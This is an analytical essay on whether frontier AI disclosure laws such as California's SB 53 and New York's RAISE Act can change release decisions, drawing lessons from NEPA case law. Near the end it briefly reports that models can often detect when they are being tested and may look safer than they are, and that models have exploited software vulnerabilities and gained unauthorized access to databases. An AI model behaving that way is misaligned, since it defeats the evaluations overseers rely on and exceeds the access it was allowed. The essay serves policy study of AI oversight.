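# Whether frontier AI disclosure laws can change release decisions or only document them

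## NEPA's rule that assessment comes before decision

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most capable AI models to assess whether a model could cause severe harm, and to publish the results or give them to a public authority. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws since 2024. After the assessment, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model to people outside the company. The duty to assess might change that decision, or it might only leave a record of what the developer knew when it released the model.

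American environmental lawyers have argued over the same problem for more than fifty years. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), in force since January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they decide on it. It was the first federal statute to regulate by "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. NEPA is a good comparison for the AI laws because it relies almost entirely on requiring the study to come before the decision. It sets no pollution limits and lists no forbidden projects.

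### The detailed statement

The Act opens with policy and goes on to procedure. Section 101 commits the federal government to "use all practicable means" to protect the environment, so far as other essential national policies allow. Section 102 lists what agencies must actually do, and most of the litigation has been about one paragraph of it, section 102(2)(C). Whenever officials recommend or report on a proposal for a major federal action that significantly affects the environment, they have to include a "detailed statement". In the original text this covered five things:

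- the environmental impact of the proposed action
- the adverse effects that nobody could avoid if it went ahead
- the alternatives to it
- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve

Lawyers call the document an environmental impact statement.

The paragraph also requires officials to include the statement in their recommendation, so they must have it ready when they propose the action rather than write it after the decision. The statement must then accompany the proposal through the agency's review. Before writing it, the responsible official must consult any federal agency with special expertise in the matter. The finished statement goes to the President, the public and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created.

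Most federal actions never need a full environmental impact statement. Agencies exempt routine categories of action in advance, and for doubtful cases they write a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether the effects could be significant. About 99% of those assessments end in a finding of no significant impact, according to *How the White House Can Reform NEPA* (2025), a paper by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) that argues for narrowing the law. The remaining actions need the full statement, which can be extremely long.

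The Uinta Basin Railway in Utah went through the full NEPA process, on dates given in the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). In 2020 a group of seven counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, for permission to build 88 miles of track from an oil-producing basin to the national network. The Board published a draft environmental impact statement in October 2020, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement, published in August 2021, ran to more than 3,600 pages and identified significant harm to wetlands, land use and recreation. The Board approved the line in December 2021 because it judged that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the damage. NEPA allows an agency to approve a project even when the assessment finds significant harm.

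Senator Henry Jackson, the Act's principal sponsor, called the procedures of section 102 "action-forcing" and said at a Senate hearing that without them, the lofty declarations of section 101 would be nothing more than declarations. The D.C. Circuit quoted him in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The Commission was a good example of the problem. Before NEPA, it had maintained that it had no legal authority to consider the environmental effects of nuclear plants, apart from radiation hazards, and another appeals court had agreed. NEPA removed that argument for every federal agency.

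NEPA's "action-forcing" procedures force officials to consider, in writing, the damage, the alternatives and the irreversible commitments before they choose. Officials who do this will sometimes choose differently. Jackson expected somewhat more from the procedure, telling the Senate it would ensure that some stated consideration of national policy justified any unavoidable harm. But section 102 does not specify what an agency must do when the findings are bad.

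### How the courts read the duty

*Calvert Cliffs*, named after a nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay, was the first ruling to interpret the Act in detail. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed plants in two steps, first for construction and then for operation, and its staff wrote a detailed environmental statement at each step. Under the Commission's new rules, the hearing boards that reviewed the staff's work would ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. The Commission thought it was enough for the statement to be in the file, since the Act requires only that it "accompany" the proposal.

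The D.C. Circuit said this reading made a mockery of the Act, because if "accompany" meant only physical proximity, the Act would require officials only to pass along unopened folders. The court held that an agency must consider environmental factors at every important stage where it could still change the action.

The court's reasoning on half-built plants is even more useful for thinking about AI. Some plants, including Calvert Cliffs, had received construction permits before anyone considered their environmental effects. The Commission was willing to collect reports and draft statements while these plants were being built, but it refused to act on them until the hearing on the operating licence. Construction would continue on the original plans whatever the reports revealed. The court pointed out that altering a finished plant may be very expensive, so either the owner would pay heavily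 or the public would put up with the harm, and it thought the latter "all too probable". The licence hearing could become "a hollow exercise". The court did not order a halt to construction, but it told the Commission to consider design changes, and to consider a temporary halt very seriously, while changes were still affordable.

This opinion was about as demanding a reading as NEPA ever received, but it still left the final choice with the agency. The judges wrote that courts had to reverse a decision if the agency had reached it without a full, good-faith balancing of environmental factors. Courts probably could not reverse a decision on its merits unless the balance was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight.

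The Supreme Court later closed most of that opening. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), Methow Recreation had applied for a permit to develop a ski resort in a national forest, and the Forest Service wrote a statement on the environmental effects, including those on wildlife and air quality. The statement outlined steps that might reduce the harm but, according to FindLaw's summary of the case, described them as "merely conceptual". An appeals court held that NEPA obliged the Service to mitigate the damage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that NEPA prescribes a process to prevent uninformed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones. An agency must take a "hard look" at the consequences and discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but it need not carry out any of that mitigation. Once it has properly identified the harm, it may decide that other values matter more.

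Once an agency has examined and disclosed a risk, NEPA leaves it free to run that risk, however large. This is perhaps tolerable for small harms, but it looks stranger for catastrophic ones, which are what the AI laws are mostly about. *Administrative Bulkheads*, a 2021 law review article by Tsuda, argues that courts and agencies have read NEPA to give no coherent instructions on risks of low probability and very large scale. The Council on Environmental Quality's regulations partly addressed such risks by requiring a "worst-case analysis" until 1986, when the Council replaced it with a duty to consider reasonably foreseeable significant harms (Saren, *Using AI in NEPA Review*, 2025). The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson*. Tsuda would restore some of the earlier severity with a "bulkhead rule", named after the watertight partitions in a ship, which would require heavier analysis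 whenever a possible harm could spread beyond one locality. The proposal is sensible, but it only adds procedure, so an agency that completed the heavier analysis could still go ahead.

*Seven County* concerned how strictly courts should enforce the procedure itself. The D.C. Circuit had struck down the Utah railway's approval because the 3,600-page statement contained too little about the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed, with no justice dissenting from the result. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told courts to give agencies substantial deference on a statement's length, breadth and detail. It also held that the Board did not have to study drilling and refining projects separate from the railway. Under the ruling, a deficient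 statement no longer necessarily undoes an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project had it studied more.

Commentators disagree about how new this is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the standards of review, modified them or announced entirely new ones. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcome the ruling as the end of an era in which some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a weapon against infrastructure. Glicksman (2025) uses the subtitle of his *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to remark sarcastically that sweeping deference has become a bedrock principle "all of a sudden". The Court's claim that NEPA is purely procedural had been settled 36 years earlier in *Robertson*. The deference and the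 softer remedy matter more in practice, because an agency that doesn't expect close review in court has less reason to be thorough in its own assessment.

### What Congress and the White House changed

Congress had already trimmed the law by then. Statements had become slow as well as long. Saren reports that they took an average of 4.5 years to complete across the government, and that a quarter took more than six. In response, Congress set deadlines and page limits in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, an agency now has two years to complete a statement, though it can extend the deadline in writing. The limit is 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of extraordinary complexity. The amendments also confine the study to reasonably foreseeable effects and a reasonable range of alternatives, and direct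 agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the statement under the agency's supervision. They define a "major federal action" as one under substantial federal control and responsibility, which excludes projects in which the government has only a minor part.

NEPA is a short statute, and since 1978 most of the working detail had come from binding rules that the Council on Environmental Quality issued under an executive order of President Carter. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's order and directed the Council to rescind the rules, which it did with effect from April 11, 2025. Agencies now follow the amended statute and their own procedures, without a common set of binding rules. But a president cannot repeal section 102(2)(C) by executive order, and it still requires agencies to include the statement in the recommendation. As of 2026, NEPA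 studies are shorter and courts supervise them more loosely, but agencies must still complete them before making the decision.

### Study, mitigate, stop

Environmental law can require agencies to do more than study harm. Several states copied NEPA and added to it. Ferester's master's thesis, *Comparing Federal and State Environmental Planning Laws* (1991), found that these "little NEPAs" contain the substantive law that the federal Act lacks. The best known is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA). A California agency writes a report much like the federal statement. If the report shows significant harm, the agency must adopt feasible mitigation measures or alternatives. Where they are not feasible, it must formally find that specific overriding benefits of the project outweigh the remaining harm. A damaging project can still be approved. But if the ski resort in *Robertson*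 had come under CEQA, "merely conceptual" mitigation would not have been enough, and officials would have had to formally give their reasons for accepting any remaining harm.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 can stop a project outright, because it requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions do not jeopardize the continued existence of a protected species. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power corporation, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam, at a cost of more than $100 million, and the reservoir threatened to wipe out a three-inch fish called the snail darter. The Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the project. It refused to weigh the value of the dam against the value of the fish because Congress had not allowed that comparison. Congress then created a committee with power to grant exemptions. The committee refused one for Tellico, and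 in 1979 Congress exempted the dam by statute.

Under NEPA, money already spent on a project, such as the half-built reactors, weakens a late finding, which is why the judges in *Calvert Cliffs* wanted the review early. Under the Endangered Species Act, the money spent made no difference, and a finding that came when the dam was almost complete still stopped it. A duty to study therefore depends much more on early timing than a prohibition does.

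Both types of duty can apply to the same decision. A water pollution law of 1970 barred the Atomic Energy Commission from licensing a plant that discharged into navigable waters unless the responsible authority certified that the plant would meet water quality standards. The D.C. Circuit treated that certificate as a minimum condition for the licence and held that the Commission still had to do its own NEPA balancing. The AI equivalent of the certificate requirement would be a release condition, meaning a legal rule that allows a developer to release a model only if it passes a stated safety test.

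Three questions are enough to place any AI disclosure law on this range.

1. Must risk findings exist before the release decision? A risk finding is the result of an assessment of whether a model could cause severe harm and whether its safeguards suffice. NEPA, CEQA and the Endangered Species Act all require the equivalent knowledge in advance, and a law that does not is weaker than the weakest of them.
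2. Can a finding lead a developer to halt? Under NEPA it can, if officials change their minds or the politics turn against them. CEQA adds a legal push, since harm that the agency could feasibly reduce has to be reduced before approval.
3. Does any law forbid release on a bad finding? Only the Endangered Species Act does the equivalent, and *TVA v. Hill* is what it looks like.

### The order of events in an AI release

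Whether a finding comes before the decision depends on when the decision is made, which is less obvious for a frontier model than for a railway.

Training comes first. The developer runs a very large computation over weeks or months to produce the model, and much of the money is spent at this stage. The company's staff often start using the model for programming and research soon afterwards, or start earlier with unfinished versions. Some risks begin with this internal use, even without a release, because someone could steal the model or it could take harmful actions on the company's own systems.

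Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then run capability tests to see whether the model could seriously help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They may switch off the model's protections during these tests to see the most it can do. The developer also builds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering dangerous answers, and limiting who gets access, and tests whether people can get around them.

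At some point the company picks a launch date, and it may do so before testing is finished. Marketing, customers' contracts and a competitor's plans can all influence the date. Senior managers or a committee review the test results and formally approve the release, which then goes to everyone or to selected customers first. A developer can later withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) it has published.

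Companies differ in how they develop models and the stages overlap, but the resemblance to nuclear plants is close enough to be worrying. Training corresponds roughly to construction, and release to the operating licence. A developer that first looks hard at the risks in the week before launch has already spent the money and announced the date, which puts it in a similar position to the Commission reviewing a finished reactor. Adding a filter to a model or delaying its release by a month is much easier than rebuilding a cooling system, so a late finding could change more in AI than it could at Calvert Cliffs. But a review tied to release comes too late to prevent problems during internal use.

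Managers approve a release before it happens, perhaps by days or weeks. A developer can therefore comply with a law that requires a document by the time of release even if staff wrote the document after the approval. NEPA avoids this problem by requiring agencies to attach the impact statement to the recommendation.

A larger difference between NEPA and the AI laws is who has to obey them. NEPA binds public agencies and reaches private companies only when they need something from the government, such as a permit. For a nuclear plant, the company wrote an environmental report, but the Commission's staff then had to write their own statement, other agencies commented on it, and a hearing board reviewed the result. The AI laws bind private firms directly, and the same developer builds the model, assesses it and decides whether to release it. Opponents of a project have usually enforced NEPA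 by asking a court to strike down the government's approval, but where no permit exists, there is no approval to strike down. Unlike an agency, which must give the public reasons for what it does, a company has to give reasons for launching a product only if a law requires it.

An AI law would also need to require a study with a broader scope. After *Seven County*, an agency may leave out the effects of separate projects that other people might build later. Much of the harm feared from a released model would come from what other people do with it, so an AI law with the same limit would miss much of what it is meant to cover.

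California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, their written protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk. It also requires them to issue a transparency report on each new model by the time of release. New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers. Illinois has a similar law, which also calls for a report on each model by the time of release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to such models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and its signatories give a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them.

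## Three views of what disclosure duties can do

California tried a tougher bill before it passed SB 53. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm, and it would have prohibited some releases. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of academics for advice. In 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it.

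Supporters of disclosure laws agree much more on what the laws should say than on what they are for. Some think the duties only record decisions that companies have already made, and want the law to set a condition for release as well. Others expect the duties to change decisions indirectly, since a company that has published a promise can face consequences for breaking it. A third group mainly wants evidence for later laws and thinks it is too early for government to control releases. Many people hold more than one of these views, and at least one prominent supporter has changed his mind.

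### The case for a release condition

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made this case in its November 2025 paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI likes SB 53 as a first step towards transparency but objects to Congress copying it and stopping there. Its main complaint is that if a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model people are already using, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk "in any way". The Supreme Court likewise left federal agencies free not to reduce the harms they identify in *Robertson*, the ski resort case.

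SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but ARI thinks this is worth little without a minimum standard for what the framework contains. A company could write, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. A company with a better framework could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version. Nobody checks compliance systematically, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If ARI is right, a developer could obey the law and still release a model it knows is dangerous.

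ARI preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed. It required reasonable safeguards and told companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, so the state would have had some recourse against a company whose promises were too weak. But in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign RAISE only after legislators accepted a rewrite based on the California law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated back some measures that went beyond California's, but not the release clause.

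The argument came up again at the federal level in May 2026, when the press reported that the White House was considering government review of new models before release, though a bad review might not block anything. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, replied that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Hatheway found this as worrying as it was reassuring, because the public was depending on the discretion of a few executives. Hatheway also doubted that reviewers under the industry's influence would do any better, so a release condition would also need independent reviewers to apply it.

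Another view starts from the size of the possible harm. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, observes that when a chemical plant explodes, the law compensates the victims through insurance, bonds and liability. These all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers themselves describe, so the piece calls for licensing, independent testing before release and legal authority to halt.

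The same piece argues that large financial commitments give a company a strong reason not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it, a problem the judges in *Calvert Cliffs* would have recognized. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, while preparing to sell shares to the public. This seems to me the most serious problem for any law that leaves the release decision with the developer, since the cost of acting on a bad finding keeps rising while the legal duty stays the same.

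### How a published promise could change a decision

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the academics whom Newsom had asked for advice, makes the fullest argument for indirect influence. It takes no position on any bill but recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state would rely on developers' expertise, because they know their models best, and require them to publish what they find. Independent evaluators would then check those findings. Whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system would reveal things that companies omit from their own accounts.

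Their reasons come largely from industries that hid what they knew. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The industry had lobbied to keep it that short. Lawsuits eventually made the companies' internal documents public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

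The oil industry's history is similar. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published an optimistic booklet on fossil fuels six months after an engineer warned its internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues think outside assessment of these risks could have rewarded the more responsible companies and given policymakers better information. They add that AI companies need not have the same motives, and that many have asked for transparency.

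They predict from this history that a developer would be better protected from safety-related lawsuits if it published its safety practices and had outsiders verify them. Developers with suspect practices would be the most exposed. Companies would therefore face pressure from courts as well as regulators, and no official would have to approve a release.

SB 53 adds a legal duty to the voluntary promises leading developers had already made to test for severe risks and set up safety protocols. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the bill as turning those promises into law to create a level playing field. A company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Requiring both to keep their promises reduces that risk.

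Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 on similar grounds. It said the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, and contrasted this with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Earlier in 2025, in response to a draft of the academics' report, Anthropic had called transparency an inexpensive way to increase consumer trust and get companies to compete in useful ways.

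Others have found the same mechanism outside the state laws. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House to set up internal controls and hire external auditors. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that publishing such a promise could let the Federal Trade Commission punish a company that breaks it. The auditors' work would also help a court tell recklessness from a true accident.

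Disclosure duties probably affect release decisions indirectly, by giving managers reasons to act on bad test results. Once a company publishes what it will do about dangerous capabilities, its managers know that employees could report a breach, that customers will read the test results, and that a court might read them later. When a test goes badly, the managers delay the release or add safeguards to avoid the trouble that would follow. Because this happens inside the company, the effect is hard to observe even if it is large.

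Holding companies to their published plans also requires that outsiders can detect a broken promise and that the penalty is large enough to matter, and SB 53 is fairly weak on both. Legislators deleted its requirement for third-party audits shortly before passing it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the law lets companies redact trade secrets from their published plans without giving officials a right to see the redacted parts. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, while the five Bay Area companies the law covered were together worth nearly $5.7 trillion. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization, told the outlet that even a low fine sends a message to companies as "transactional" as these. She may be right, but the fine is small compared with the revenue from a major release.

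Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary, a passage ARI quotes against SB 53. Illinois has since addressed part of the problem with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of large developers. It is the first such requirement in any state, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. An audit can catch a company that ignores its framework, but it does less when the framework commits the company to very little.

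### Disclosure as evidence for later laws

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 support the case for waiting. He objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security". In a passage that Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes, he also said that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply stringent standards to a large system's most basic functions.

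Newsom's third reason was about evidence. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) rejects a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of where their capabilities are heading. In the same passage, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this hard to follow. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he pointed out that the bill mainly required companies that spent $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. The objection is fair. The veto makes more sense if Newsom meant that the state should study the technology first and then decide how much to demand.

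The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difficulty Newsom described the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. In response, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", which includes public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. These measures impose relatively little burden if the feared risks turn out to be small, and they help governments target later rules if the risks are real.

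Supporters of SB 53 soon described the law in these terms. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that its transparency requirements were "evidence-generating policy" for a situation in which "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes California as choosing disclosure over controls on capabilities, in the belief that disclosure could supply the information future policy will need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November 2026, presents the evidence dilemma as the problem that SB 53 was meant to ease.

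On this view, SB 53 succeeds if it leaves the legislature better informed when it next considers regulating AI. A company can comply and still release a risky model, but that is only a minor criticism of the law.

Holders of this view also rely on the danger of bad rules, because evidence alone doesn't explain why government should stay out of release decisions in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that SB 1047 had a good idea at its heart. But he worried that precise tests would be too rigid and would quickly go out of date. A company might then work on passing an old test while a new danger went unexamined.

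Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more worried about power. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), he argued that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to understand, and that the body would attract political pressure from both the industry and groups opposed to AI. He still wanted some government involvement, but thought private organizations could do much of the verification of safety claims.

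Two months later, Ball thought the problem was happening. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argued that a new executive order, officially a voluntary testing programme, had in practice become a requirement for federal approval. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval, so officials without a standard would refuse every request. He accepted in the same piece that the government was right to take catastrophic risk seriously. Ball now works for OpenAI, one of the companies affected, though he wrote that the views were his own. His argument is strong against officials who improvise, but much weaker against a release condition with a published test.

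### Where the holders overlap

The case for waiting holds only until the risks are definite enough for precise legislation, and Amodei thinks they now are. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had backed transparency because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and disclosure would show when they had become clear enough to legislate. He cites the hacking abilities of Mythos as the main evidence that they have.

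Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft. Limiting the testing to four areas partly addresses Ball's worry about scope. Amodei also asks for protections against political favouritism but doesn't describe them in much detail.

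The Carnegie paper does not go as far, but it doesn't treat disclosure as the end goal either. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says it should not be the final chapter. It also expects many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release, which assumes that governments will be able to allow or refuse it. ARI used almost the same words about a first step a year earlier, and quoted Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

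Some of the same people worked on the California and Carnegie reports. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report, helped write the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Ball was on the Carnegie report's advisory group. The arguments for enforceable promises and for gathering evidence have therefore developed within a fairly small group of people, and it is unsurprising that they fit together so well.

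John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) falls between those two arguments. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, which is also the reason for gathering evidence first. He also values transparency because it holds developers to their safety commitments. A free-market think tank and an advocacy group for AI regulation thus both support disclosure as a first step, though they would likely disagree about almost everything that should follow.

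### Where they part

The first disagreement is about whether a company's own promises are worth enforcing. If a framework named a dangerous result and committed the company to halt when it occurred, that would support the people who expect indirect effects, especially if the company kept the commitment the first time a model triggered it. If a developer rewrote its framework shortly before a release that the old version would have blocked, that would support ARI's criticism.

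Even a good promise may not affect a release if outsiders learn of a bad finding only on launch day. Disclosure could then change the decision only if managers feared the reaction beforehand. Evidence that disclosure duties change decisions would be a release that a company demonstrably delayed or restricted because of one. A delay that a government ordered, or that the company would have chosen anyway, would not be evidence. If release decisions look the same with and without the duties, the laws mostly produce records.

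People who value disclosure as evidence need the documents to be informative. It would be a good sign if a later rule drew on facts that companies published only because the law required it. Heavy redaction would be a bad sign, as would test methods too different to allow comparison between companies' results. Amodei's change of mind is weak support for this view, because Anthropic learned what Mythos could do by building it and would have known without SB 53.

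A release condition needs tests good enough to justify a ban. The case for one would be stronger if independent evaluators, given the same model and a standard published in advance, usually reached the same verdict, and if officials applied that standard equally to rival companies. But Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which could make a dangerous model look safer than it is. An official pass for such a model would create the false sense of security that Newsom complained about.

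Finally, the case for gathering evidence first depends on how much warning a catastrophe would give. The Carnegie paper reports that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Gathering evidence first is a reasonable plan if incidents like these continue to come before anything much worse and legislatures respond to them. If either condition fails, waiting will have been a mistake.

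## Whether US state laws require risk findings before release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. This requirement is in section 22757.12(c) of the Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online collection of AI laws, gives in full. Managers approve a release before the launch, so although the largest developers need some risk findings by launch day, this deadline doesn't require them to have any when they decide to launch. NEPA's impact statement, by contrast, has to accompany the recommendation.

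### What a developer must publish by launch day

The Act requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish seven items, none of which is a risk finding. They are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

Only "large" developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frontier AI frameworks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release a frontier model without publishing anything about catastrophic risk.

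Section 22757.12(c) only indirectly requires a large developer to test a model before releasing it. The developer must summarize the results of its assessments in a document due by launch day, so it needs to have results by then.

It is less clear how much assessment the Act requires before release. The summaries cover only assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. If the framework leaves out a type of risk, or schedules a test for after the release, the developer has nothing to summarize for that risk or test. The Act also doesn't mention finished tests, so a developer could apparently publish interim results if it was honest about them. A separate rule prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

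A developer can also change its framework before telling the public, because it has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version and a justification. It could drop a test, release a model a week later, and explain the change after people were using the model. Large developers also describe in the framework how they decide whether an updated model counts as "substantially modified", so they have some control over which updates need a report.

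### The finding, the decision and the publication

SB 53 restricts only when a developer publishes a risk finding, which can't be later than the model's launch. In practice, the developer must also obtain the finding before launch, because staff have to write it up. But the Act doesn't require the finding to come before managers decide to release the model, which is the order NEPA relies on.

Consider two imaginary large developers, both of which launch on the same day.

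| Days before launch | Developer that finishes tests first | Developer that fixes the date first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Staff begin the risk tests | Staff begin the risk tests |
| 42 | Tests continue | Managers approve the release and promise customers a date |
| 30 | Staff finish the tests | Tests continue |
| 21 | Managers read the results, approve the release and set a date | Tests continue |
| 3 | Staff finish the report | Staff finish the tests |
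| 1 | Nothing further | Staff finish the report |
| 0 | The developer publishes the report and releases the model | The developer publishes the report and releases the model |

Both have met the deadline, and their reports could be identical word for word.

Suppose the last test shows that the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer that tested first learns this nine days before its managers decide, and before anyone has promised a date. Its managers can order a new filter and another round of tests without disappointing a customer. The developer that fixed the date first learns it three days before launch. Its managers can still cancel, and perhaps they would. They might instead add whatever filter the engineers can get ready in time and describe the result in careful language in the report. Both responses are consistent with the publication deadline.

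The duty to publish by launch day is still useful when a developer sets its release date early, because an employee has to write down any bad result before the model is released and can take it to managers. The early approval may also be conditional. If managers genuinely make the launch depend on good test results, they make the real decision after the finding, and there is nothing wrong with setting a date in advance.

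Outsiders cannot tell a conditional approval from a final one. The transparency report must state the model's release date, but not when the tests ended or when managers approved the release, so a reader can learn what the developer knew by launch day but not whether it knew this when it decided. SB 53 comes closest to requiring assessment before approval by making developers describe in their frameworks how they review assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". The strength of that requirement depends on what each developer commits to in its framework.

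Supporters of the bill sometimes described it as if this problem didn't arise. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators before the final vote, quotes a letter in which the Secure AI Project and its allies praise the bill for making large developers publish the results of their "pre-deployment assessments". The phrase is accurate, but it applies to both developers in the table, because tests that end three days before launch are also pre-deployment.

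### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing the same core template, and all three include the timing rule.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's wording to require the report "before, or concurrently with," deploying the model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same wording for the amended Act. New York also has the same two levels of duty as California, so it requires risk findings only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

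New York gives its regulator slightly more discretion. A new office within the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. In theory, the office could require risk findings some weeks before a release. The bill's examples are more modest, such as information after a safety incident or copies of the frameworks. A developer would probably object that requiring earlier publication contradicts the word "concurrently".

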